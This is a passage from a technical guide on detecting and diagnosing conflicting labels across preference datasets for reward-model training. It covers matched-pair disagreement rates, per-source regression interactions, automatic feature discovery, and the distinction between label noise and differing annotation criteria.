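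The developer reads the prompts and finds that in 625 of the 1,000 matches, C's user states a plan to hurt someone and A's user does not. The embeddings barely capture this difference, so these matches are false. The labels differ on 512 of the 625 false matches and on 68 of the 375 genuine ones, which gives the genuine matches a disagreement rate of 18%, with an interval of 14% to 22%. Two annotators with identical instructions disagreed at the same rate in the earlier relabelling example.

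The 240 conflicts between A and B are more reliable. The labels differ on 80 of the 100 matched pairs that concern questions like the one about cleaning products, but on only 160 of the other 900 (18%). This concentration isn't visible in the overall figure of 24%, so the developer should always break the count down by topic. Some of the 240 conflicts are label noise, which the developer has to subtract before using the count to measure a difference in criteria.

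The intervals in the table assume that the matched pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt may not be. Duplicate prompts cause the same problem, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it essential to remove them from PKU-SafeRLHF. If the 1,000 pairs came from 250 prompts, with four pairs each and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, the interval for A and B would widen to about 20% to 28%. A single record in one source can also match several in the other, and the developer should keep only the closest match.

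Even a large set of matched pairs may not represent the sources. Short, common questions match more often than long conversations. Refusals tend to use similar wording, so pairs containing a refusal match more easily than pairs of long answers, and A and B are also most likely to differ on pairs containing a refusal. Suppose that questions like the one about cleaning products make up 10% of the matched pairs but only 5% of A. Reweighting the two groups to A's mix gives 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 17.8% = 20.9% instead of 24%. Reweighting by topic cannot correct for differences within a topic, or for topics with no matches at all. Most of C's prompts have no similar prompt in A, so the 375 genuine matches are little guide to how A's annotators would have labelled the rest of C.

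### Two labels per pair in PKU-SafeRLHF

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different responses in 53.83% of pairs. They call their data BeaverTails, but the files they link to are the 10,000-pair release of PKU-SafeRLHF. Unrelated labels would differ on about half the pairs, so helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly opposed in this release.

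The written guidelines explain much of the conflict. Annotators judge helpfulness mainly by accuracy, then by how informative the response is and how well it follows the instructions. They judge safety separately, and the guidelines warn that it often conflicts with the other criteria when the request is unsafe. In one published pair, both responses explain how to break into a government database, and the more detailed one won on helpfulness but lost on harmlessness. In another, a user asks how to bribe an official, and the refusal won on both criteria, so the labels don't always conflict when one response answers and the other refuses.

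Annotator error is unlikely to be the main cause. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports agreement of between 82% and 88% among crowdworkers, quality checkers, researchers and GPT-4, so they disagreed on at most 18% of judgements. These figures probably overstate independent agreement, because the annotators could see GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning. The figures also describe the later, larger dataset, but 18% is still far below 54%.

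The conflict rate probably depends on whether the responses are safe. Under the ranking rules in *BeaverTails*, a response with more guidance and objective facts counts as safer than a bare refusal. If annotators applied similar rules in PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness and safety labels should often agree when both responses are safe. When both are unsafe, extra detail tends to increase both helpfulness and harm, so the labels should often conflict. Safety labels may also be noisier in these two groups. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found it hard to tell which response was safer when both were safe or both unsafe, so the only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs it used to train its reward model were the 51,166 with one safe and one unsafe response. A developer should therefore report separate conflict rates for pairs with two safe responses, two unsafe responses, and one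 of each.

Some of the same pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have a third label, for which annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. Where the separate labels conflict, a developer can estimate which criterion the annotators put first by counting how often the combined label agrees with each. Other datasets set the priority by rule. For example, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) builds a comparison dataset that uses the helpfulness label if both responses are harmless and the harmlessness label otherwise. If a pool contained both that dataset and the original helpfulness labels, every conflict between them would involve at least one harmful response and would come from the rule.

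Safety judgements can also change when the safety policy does. *CourtGuard* (2026) rejudged PKU-SafeRLHF's responses under a policy based on the standards of MLCommons, an industry group. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline responses, which gave neutrally worded facts that someone could use to cause harm. The labels were for single responses rather than preferences, but they show how a change of policy can produce systematic conflicts.

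Conflict is less common in HelpSteer, which has ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Li and colleagues found conflicts in 11.86% of its pairs when they compared three attributes, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. A pair counts as a conflict if any two attributes favour different responses, so adding attributes tends to raise the rate. The attributes all describe aspects of a helpful answer, so they should conflict less often than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

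### Different versions of UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score in a written critique. Developers can turn these scores into preference pairs in several ways. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, compares reward models trained on the average of the four ratings with others trained on the overall score. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the average. A response can have the highest average without having the highest overall score, so the preferred response to a prompt can differ between two versions of the dataset.

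The way developers choose the rejected response hides some of these differences. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a popular version, in which the highest-scoring response is preferred and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. Suppose that two versions use this procedure with different scores and independent random draws, and that their top responses differ on a share q of prompts. If the top response is the same, both versions draw the same rejected response a third of the time. If it differs, each version must happen to reject the other's top response for the pairs to match, which has a probability of 1/9. The share of matched pairs with opposite labels is therefore

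(q/9) / ((1 − q)/3 + q/9) = q / (3 − 2q)

If the top responses differ on 30% of prompts, only 12.5% of the matched pairs have opposite labels. A developer can avoid this discrepancy by using the original scores to compare the two rankings on all six pairs of responses to each prompt.

The filtering counts in *MAPES* (2026) show that the scores don't always favour the same response. The paper started with a version of UltraFeedback already converted to pairs and kept 43,080 pairs that had complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen response and no more than 6,000 tokens. It then discarded pairs in which the chosen response did not score higher on any of the four criteria, and used 21,828 pairs in its experiments. Some of the discarded pairs will have been ties, so the counts do not give a disagreement rate.

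### Finding contradictions among similar prompts

Many sources have too few matched pairs to count. Song and colleagues instead look for records with similar prompts whose labels seem to follow opposite principles, even if the responses differ. Their method approximates the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among members of a group.

They first build a neighbour graph by embedding the prompts in a dataset and linking each record to the 15 others with the most similar prompts.

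Next, they measure how each neighbour changes a language model's prediction of the record's label. For HH-RLHF, the model receives a conversation and its two responses in random order, and they record the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice. They then repeat this with the neighbour and its label in front as an example. The shift in log-likelihood is

ΔLL(i, j) = log P(label of i | record i, neighbour j with its label) − log P(label of i | record i)

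If the annotator's choice has a probability of 0.6 without the example and 0.2 with it, the shift is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. A strongly negative shift suggests that the neighbour's label follows a different principle.

They averaged each record's 15 shifts and compared the result with its neighbours' averages. In HH-RLHF, they flagged the 8,500 records furthest from the median in either direction, about 5% of the training set. The neighbours made the label much less likely for records at the low end, while records at the high end had labels that were very unlikely on their own and that the neighbours made only somewhat more likely. They then paired each flagged record with the neighbour that lowered the label's probability most.

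HelpSteer2 required a different procedure because its annotators rated responses individually, from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues searched the 8,433 top-rated responses for those that, when used as examples, made other top-rated responses less likely, and found 344. They then searched the neighbours of those 344 for similar responses rated 0 or 1, which gave 70 pairs.

Finally, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged record with its contrasting neighbour to determine whether either label was wrong. In one pair from the HH-RLHF test set, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The preferred response suggests trying to drive first, while the rejected one recommends a bus or taxi. In the neighbouring record, a user asks for help cheating on a drink-driving charge, and the preferred response is a refusal. Gemini classified the first label as wrong.

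| Dataset | Flagged | Control | Enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 18 of 70 (25.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 4.5 times |
| HH-RLHF | 2,750 of 8,485 (32.4%) | 14.9% of 1,490 | 2.2 times |

The table counts pairs that the arbitrator confirmed as contradictions for HelpSteer2, and records whose own label the arbitrator judged wrong for HH-RLHF. The HelpSteer2 enrichment is based on only 22 confirmed pairs and has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 12.6. The HH-RLHF result is much more precise. Retraining on corrected data raised accuracy slightly.

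These results show that the flagged records are more likely to contain what the arbitrator considers an error, but they are weaker evidence of how many errors there are. Song and colleagues gave 448 flagged pairs from the HH-RLHF test set to three arbitrators, which found contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of them. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, compared with the 53% to 57% expected if each had guessed independently at its own rate. The arbitrators' instructions could also affect the count. With the HelpSteer2 prompt, for example, the arbitrator judges whether the annotator who gave the high score "lazily" missed a flaw.

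A bigger problem for diagnosing conflicts between sources is that the HH-RLHF prompt includes the guideline "Harmlessness > Helpfulness". If annotators for the helpful half of HH-RLHF correctly preferred a useful but slightly risky answer, the arbitrator could mark their label as an error. Song and colleagues also build one neighbour graph for both halves, so their method may flag a helpfulness record surrounded by harmlessness records because the two halves use different criteria. The method treats contradictions within a dataset as mistakes, so applying it unchanged to A and B could delete or reverse careful labels from one of them.

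The method takes fairly little compute. Scoring all of HH-RLHF took 9.7 hours on an A100, plus 8,500 calls to the arbitrator. Song and colleagues got slightly better results with a simpler score, each record's loss partway through preference training. This score ranked a contradictory record above a consistent one 71% of the time, compared with 66% for the neighbour method. A developer who has already trained reward models for the accuracy matrix can try ranking records by loss first, although this does not supply a contrasting neighbour.

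### Using neighbours from another source

To adapt the method to A and B, the developer retrieves two sets of neighbours for each of A's records, 15 from A and 15 from B, and averages the shifts separately:

contrast(i) = average shift from B's neighbours − average shift from A's neighbours

For the cleaning-products pair, suppose the direct answer has a probability of 0.6 without an example, 0.8 after a typical neighbour from A and 0.25 after one from B. The shifts are 0.29 and −0.88, so the contrast is about −1.16. Looking at the two averages separately helps sort the flagged records.

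| Effect of A's neighbours on A's label | Effect of B's neighbours | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely | Less likely | Different criteria, or a detail that differs between the prompts |
| Less likely | More likely | An error in A's label |
| Less likely | Less likely | An error in A's label, or an unusual prompt |

B's neighbours may be less similar to A's records than A's own neighbours are, and B's text may be formatted differently. Either could produce a contrast even if the labels don't differ. The developer should therefore choose neighbours from A that are about as similar as those from B, and use the same template for all. A useful check is to repeat the calculation with B's example labels reversed. If the contrast hardly changes, it comes from B's text, not its labels.

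The arbitrator also needs new instructions. It should first decide, without seeing any labels, whether the two records present the same choice. Then, in separate calls, it should pick the better response in each record, once under A's written instructions and once under B's. It should prioritize a criterion only if the instructions for that call do. The developer should run the same procedure on a random sample of unflagged pairs, as Song and colleagues did, and have people check some of the verdicts on both flagged and unflagged pairs.

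## Finding the response features that sources reward in opposite directions

Low accuracy in a cell of the matrix, or a high rate of opposite labels on matched pairs, shows that two sources conflict but not what they conflict about. To find out, a developer can describe each pair by its features, such as whether a response refuses or uses bullet points, and check which features win in one source and lose in the other. This works even with few or no matched pairs, as long as both sources contain pairs that differ on the same feature. For example, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that the basic helpful and harmless subsets of HH-RLHF share only 0.86% of their prompts and have no pairs with flipped labels, even though models trained on the two subsets reverse each other.

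### A regression with a term for each source

For each feature j, let zⱼ be +1 if the first response shows the feature more, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they don't differ. Let ℓ be the first response's length minus the second's. The developer shuffles the order of the responses and fits a logistic regression to the pairs from all sources:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + Σⱼ (βⱼ + δⱼₛ) zⱼ + γₛ ℓ)

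Here s is the source that the pair came from. One source is the reference, with all its δ terms set to zero, so βⱼ is the effect of feature j in that source. The interaction term δⱼₛ is the difference in that effect between source s and the reference. Each source has its own length coefficient γₛ, because otherwise a difference in how much annotators like long answers could show up as a difference in the effect of a feature correlated with length.

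Movva and colleagues fitted a similar model to Community Alignment, with groups of annotators in place of sources. They tested each feature with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the interaction terms. For a single interaction term, twice the difference in log-likelihood must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, before correcting for the number of features tested.

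This example uses 400 pairs from each of sources A, B and C. In each pair, the question touches on something dangerous and exactly one response refuses. The two responses are about equally long, so length can be ignored. Annotators depart from their instructions 10% of the time, as in the relabelling example.

| Source | Refusal wins, no stated plan to hurt someone | Refusal wins, stated plan | Refusal wins, all pairs | Coefficient, all pairs |
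| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 36 of 360 | 36 of 40 | 72 of 400 (18%) | −1.52 |
| B | 324 of 360 | 36 of 40 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 2.20 |
| C | 4 of 40 | 324 of 360 | 328 of 400 (82%) | 1.52 |

With a single feature and no length term, the coefficient is the log odds that the refusal wins. It is log(0.18/0.82) = −1.52 for A and 2.20 for B, so the sign changes between sources. With A as the reference, B's interaction term is the difference, which is 3.71 when computed before rounding. Fitting one coefficient to A and B together would give only 0.16, which would suggest that annotators hardly cared about refusals. The likelihood-ratio test clearly rejects a shared coefficient, with a statistic of about 467.

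C's coefficient also has the opposite sign to A's, even though the two sources have the same instructions. C's users mostly state a plan to hurt someone, which the regression so far leaves out because it includes only features of the responses. The developer can fit the model separately to prompts with and without a stated plan, or add interactions with that prompt feature. Without a stated plan, the coefficient is −2.20 for A and C and 2.20 for B. With one, it is 2.20 for all three. A and C therefore agree on both kinds of prompt, and A and B conflict only when the user hasn't stated a plan. C's estimate for prompts without a plan rests on just 40 pairs, but its 95% interval, about −3.2 to −1.2, is well below zero.

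### Changes of sign and changes of size

A significant interaction means a feature's effect differs between sources, but it may still have the same sign in both. If A's annotators like headings and lists slightly and B's like them a lot, a pooled reward model will learn an intermediate preference and favour them in both sources. If the effect has opposite signs in the two sources, the pooled model must be wrong about its direction in at least one of them.

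To show that a feature's coefficient changes sign between sources, the developer needs one coefficient reliably above zero and the other reliably below it. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.30 in one source and −0.05 in another, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10. The difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero, but the 95% interval for the second coefficient runs from about −0.25 to 0.15, so the second source's annotators may be indifferent to the feature or even like it a little.

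Random labelling errors can also change the size of a coefficient. If refusals win 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, refusals win 70% of the time, and the coefficient falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Random flips can't reverse the sign as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, but systematic errors can. One source's labels may therefore be mistaken even when the sign changes between sources.

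The MultiPref dataset has a clear example of sources favouring the same feature to different degrees, because experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled the same pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each group's labels favoured 40 traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score for longer responses was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The gap between experts and non-experts was therefore at least 0.05, while two sets of labels from the same type of human annotator differed by at most 0.02 on any trait.

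### Discovering features automatically

A developer who tests only the features they have thought of can miss the one that matters. Movva and colleagues' method, What's In My Human Feedback, finds candidate features in the data. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

They first embedded both responses in each pair and subtracted the second embedding from the first. The result describes how the two responses differ, but its 1,536 numbers have no obvious meaning individually. So they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few recurring patterns. It had 32 patterns available and used about four per pair. Each pattern is a feature, with a positive value if the first response shows it more and a negative value if the second does. Adding the prompt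 to the embeddings didn't consistently improve predictions of the labels.

Next, they had GPT-5 look at five pairs with large values of a feature and describe what distinguished the responses. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. To check a description, they gave it to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, along with 300 held-out pairs, and asked which response in each pair fitted it better. They kept the description for which GPT-5-mini's answers correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests.

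Finally, they fitted a logistic regression of the label on each feature in turn, controlling for the difference in word count. They report the effect as a change in win rate:

Δwin-rate = average over pairs of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

The change is the first response's chance of winning when it has the feature minus its chance when the other response has it. A change of −31 points means that, when the two responses are equally long, the one with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the one without it about 65.5%.

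The features capture much of what predicts the labels in some datasets, but less in others. Movva and colleagues compared the features with a fine-tuned reward model by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Failing to find an opposed feature in HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

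Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained why they chose a response. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

### What the features show about refusals and tone

These are some of the features Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | The response... | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
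| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | is uncertain or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues confirmed that the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature mostly compare a correct refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe answer, and that the unsafe answer usually won. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the response that complies with a harmful request tends to lose. LMArena's penalty for avoiding sexual content stayed the same when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of the penalty for refusing.

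The two HH-RLHF rows fit the dataset's two halves, although they look contradictory. Annotators of the helpful half would mark down an evasive answer to an ordinary question, and annotators of the harmless half would mark down cooperation with a violent request. A feature defined only as "refuses" would mix the two, and its coefficient would depend on how many prompts of each kind the sample contained, as happened with A and C.

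Each dataset in the table had its own autoencoder, so the LMArena and HH-RLHF features are related but not identical, and the difference between −31 and −14 isn't an interaction term. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5-mini annotate 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets for all 12. They then computed the length-controlled change in win rate as before, leaving out any feature that occurred in less than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

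Several features raised a response's win rate in some sources and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the most negative effect of all the features compared. Responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences tended to win on Reddit and lose in Community Alignment. The sources generally split into two groups, with Reddit and LMArena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other. Developers who mix data from a forum or public voting site with data from recruited annotators should therefore check for conflicts over tone as well as safety.

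### Preferences a dataset can measure and preferences it expresses

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (the features on which a dataset's paired responses differ) from expressed preferences (the features that predict which response wins). In Community Alignment, for example, 14% of pairs differ in whether a response recommends minimalist, budget-friendly choices, but recommending them changes the win rate by 0%, so this preference is measurable but not expressed.

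A zero like that is different from having no data. Community Alignment has no data on refusals, since none of its 31 features is about them. In PRISM, giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly raises the win rate by 44 points, and 23% of pairs differ in this way. PRISM's annotators also marked down responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points) and those that asserted definite opinions (−8), so they seem to have wanted responses that discussed the topic with some balance.

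A regression on both datasets therefore can't properly estimate how they differ on refusals. If the software shrinks coefficients that have little data behind them towards zero, as many packages do by default, Community Alignment's annotators will look indifferent to refusals even though they rarely had to judge one. The developer should report, next to each feature's coefficient, how many pairs in each source differ on that feature, and mark the effect as unmeasured if there are too few.

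Developers can find the measurable features without labels. For example, a developer who plans to collect new data can check whether the candidate responses differ on refusals before paying anyone to compare them.

### Hand-picked traits

Feedback Forensics starts from a fixed list of 40 traits instead of discovering features. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides which response in each pair shows a trait more, or that the trait doesn't apply. Findeis and colleagues then calculate

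κ = 2 × (share of applicable pairs where the response with the trait wins) − 1
strength = κ × (share of all pairs where the trait applies)

κ is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Here it is on the same scale as Movva and colleagues' change in win rate, except that it doesn't control for length.

In a comparison of MultiPref, LMArena and PRISM, most traits had similar strength in all three. Politeness was an exception, with strengths of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.15 respectively. These values differ in size but not in sign, since LMArena's users appear not to care about politeness either way. The clearest changes of sign are in κ.

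| Trait | κ, MultiPref | κ, LMArena | κ, PRISM | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 94–96% of pairs |
| More polite | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 34–58% |
| More casual language | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 7–17% |
| Less harmful information | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 6–12% |
| Refuses to answer | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.33 | 5–16% |
| More offensive | −0.70 | 0.74 | −0.43 | 1–2% |

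On LMArena, a refusal wins about one in eight of the pairs where the trait applies, while in MultiPref it wins slightly more than half. Weighting these results by the share of pairs where the trait applies gives strengths of −0.05 and 0.01, which look almost the same. Findeis and colleagues use this weighting so that rare traits don't top the ranking for a whole dataset. For diagnosing conflict, it is better to keep the win rate and the share separate, because a rare trait can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by flipping at most 1,000 of LMArena's labels.

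### Principles written by a language model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset's preferences as a short list of written principles. The method shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the label. It then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, the model uses each remaining principle to choose a response, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The final list contains the principles that are relevant to enough pairs and lead to choices that match the labels more often than not.

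A developer can compare sources by testing the same principle on each. For example, a principle that favours responses putting neutrality ahead of information picked the winner in 58.0% of the relevant pairs in PRISM but only 40.8% in LMArena. The 95% intervals, calculated from the number of relevant pairs, are about 56% to 60% and 37% to 45%. They lie on opposite sides of 50%, so this counts as a change of sign. The principle is relevant to 46% of PRISM's pairs but only 10% of LMArena's. In a third dataset, AlpacaEval, it is relevant to just 2% of pairs, so its 50% accuracy there is weak evidence either way. A preference for overly long responses, by contrast, had the same direction in all three datasets.

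A whole list of principles derived from one source can also be tested on another, much like a reward model in the accuracy matrix. Findeis and colleagues did this with two groups of PRISM annotators from different regions. Each group's list helped a language model reproduce that group's labels but not the other's. The first group's principles favored concise responses, while the second's often favored more detail. The researchers derived the lists from only 30 and 80 pairs and tested the method on the same pairs, so the contrast is better treated as a hypothesis.

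Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. When they put both sets of features into one regression, 34 of theirs and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method found something that the other missed.

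Whichever method supplies the features, each one needs a direction as well as a name. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 4,469 distinct preferences from LMArena data, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. They point out that a category such as "conciseness" doesn't by itself show whether a user wants more or less of it. Two sources could both have conciseness near the top of their lists while one rewards shorter responses and the other rewards longer ones.

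### Errors by the annotating model

All these methods rely on a language model to recognise the features. For Feedback Forensics, two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs for ten traits. When they and Gemini 2.5 Flash both marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same response 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. They agreed less often on whether a trait applied.

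If the annotating model picks the wrong response in a share e of pairs, independently of the label, the measured effect is

measured κ = (1 − 2e) × true κ

An error rate of 12% shrinks every effect by about a quarter, and one of 36% shrinks it by nearly three quarters, but neither changes the sign. The danger is that the model makes different errors in different sources, for example by missing sarcasm in Reddit comments but recognising politeness in chatbot answers.

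A second annotating model from another company can help catch this. When Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics to compare language models instead of datasets, they repeated the annotation with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two annotators agreed on the direction of 95.5% of the results that were significant for both. They disagreed most on politeness, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 relative to GPT-4o with one annotator and −0.22 with the other. A difference in politeness between two sources is therefore particularly worth rechecking.

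### Rare features

The precision of an estimate depends on how many pairs differ on the feature, not on the size of the dataset. At Movva and colleagues' 5% cutoff, only 500 of 10,000 pairs have the feature. When preferences are nearly even, the 95% interval for the change in win rate is about 9 points each way, which is too wide to determine the sign of many of the effects they report.

A few pairs can be enough to detect a strong preference. In Feedback Forensics, the two responses differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 LMArena pairs, but the more offensive response won about 87% of those 70, which gives an interval for κ of roughly 0.58 to 0.90. If a feature is rare and its effect is small, the developer can search for more pairs that contain it and annotate those instead of annotating a larger random sample.

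### Features that stand in for something else

A coefficient shows that a feature is associated with winning, not that annotators chose a response because of it. For example, refusals are usually shorter and more apologetic than answers, and controlling for length removes only the first difference. Putting related features in the same regression helps separate them, unless they nearly always occur together. Findeis and colleagues warn that several quite different lists of principles can explain the same labels equally well.

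Reading individual pairs, especially those that differ in little besides the feature, can help separate the explanations. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) selects pairs for a related purpose by scoring both responses once on a single criterion and once on overall quality. If the overall scores differ a lot but the criterion scores differ little, something else, such as fluency or formatting, probably explains the preference.

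In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. The penalty seems to be mainly for not answering the question. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist.

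If another source contained questions about cutting household emissions, annotators there would probably favor sustainability, and the regression coefficient would change sign even if both groups of annotators had the same standards. As with A and C, the developer can check for this by adding a prompt feature for whether the user asked about the environment and seeing whether the source interaction disappears. Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty in Community Alignment, because the size of the penalty also varied with annotators' politics and country.

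A source's coefficient is also an average over its annotators. Most of Community Alignment's annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A second source that recruited more people like them could have a coefficient with the opposite sign even if its instructions were the same. If a dataset records who gave each label, the developer can fit a coefficient for each annotator and compare how much the coefficients vary within and between sources. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models for PRISM and Community Alignment, splitting each user's weights into a part shared by the population and an individual part.

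## Deciding between label noise and a difference in criteria

Of the 1,000 matched pairs that A and B share, 240 have opposite labels, and the right remedy depends on whether those labels are mistakes or follow from different instructions. Some researchers treat conflicting labels as errors about a single underlying preference, and others as evidence of different standards. A more recent argument is that many labels express no stable preference at all.

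### One preference, recorded with errors

Most work on cleaning preference data assumes that each pair has one correct label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines a dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs, and cleaning as removing or correcting the unreliable ones.

The main support for this view is that reward models often improve when developers discard suspicious pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked the loss on each HH-RLHF pair over several passes of training. They then trained one reward model on the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and another on the half with the highest, and used each to train a language model. With GPT-4 as judge, the language model from the low-loss half had a 64% win rate on harmlessness prompts, compared with 40% for the full dataset and 34%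 for the high-loss half. On helpfulness prompts, the win rates were 41%, 32% and 20%, respectively.

Collaborative Reward Modeling trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. This makes it harder for a model to keep reinforcing its own mistakes. With HH-RLHF as the training data and no added noise, the method reached 77.6% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the figures were 74.4% and 64.4%. Without added noise, the method also raised accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF labels from 68.1% to 72.4%. This gain would be surprising if most of the discarded pairs followed a second standard that a model could learn from the text.

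Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, make the assumption explicit. They suppose that every pair has a noise-free preference and that annotator k reports it correctly with probability ηₖ, the annotator's reliability. If the current model gives the recorded label a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p ηₖ / (p ηₖ + (1 − p)(1 − ηₖ))

Training uses w instead of 1 as the target probability, then re-estimates each annotator's reliability as the average w over their labels. For the cleaning-products pair, suppose the model gives the refusal a probability p of 0.05 and B's annotator has a reliability of 0.9. The label's w is then 0.32. Its effect on the score gap is proportional to w − p, or 0.27, compared with 1 − p, or 0.95, in ordinary training.

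Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, using the identities of its 227 annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. When they added random errors to copies of UltraFeedback, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

Random flips are errors by construction, so these experiments show that the methods can handle noise. They don't show that every label the methods reject or downweight is noise. An annotator who carefully follows a minority standard also gets a low weight. The high-loss examples that Zhang, Jing and colleagues published seem to include both cases. In one, a new cat owner asks what they need, and the reply "What do you want to know?" beats a longer, more useful answer. In another, advice on where to hide evidence beats a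 refusal. The second label may be careful, because annotators for HH-RLHF's helpful half had to choose the more helpful response. In the pool of 300 labels from A and 100 from B, B's labels have the higher loss, so a filter that drops the quarter with the highest loss would remove all of B's labels and none of A's.

Reversing suspicious labels is a stricter test for noise than removing them, since reversal should help if the labels are simply wrong. Yeh and Li had six public reward models vote on each label and flagged those that a majority rejected. They removed or reversed the flagged labels in four datasets, trained a language model on each version and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Removal did better than reversal on all four. On HH-RLHF, the average score was 6.0 without cleaning, 7.3 after removal and 7.0 after reversal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the corresponding scores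 were 6.3, 8.5 and 3.2. Many of the flagged labels may therefore have been close calls or followed another standard. The PKU-SafeRLHF scores are erratic, though. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected also cut the score, to 3.3.

### Where the figure of 20–40% comes from

Both *RE-PO* and *Two Minds Better Than One* cite an estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. The estimate comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines noise as disagreement with a reference, such as expert labels. The paper collects published rates at which crowdworkers, language models and reward models disagreed with various references. The 34.8% for WebGPT, for example, is a reward model's disagreement rate. Zhang, Jing and colleagues reprint these figures as the noise rates of the datasets. They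 also give 35.5–41.9% for SHP, but that range seems to belong to Meta's helpfulness and safety data, since the original figure for SHP is 26.3%.

A reward model that disagrees with a third of WebGPT's labels may be wrong itself or may have learned a different criterion. The 20–40% range therefore measures disagreement, and a diagnosis can't treat it as a label error rate.

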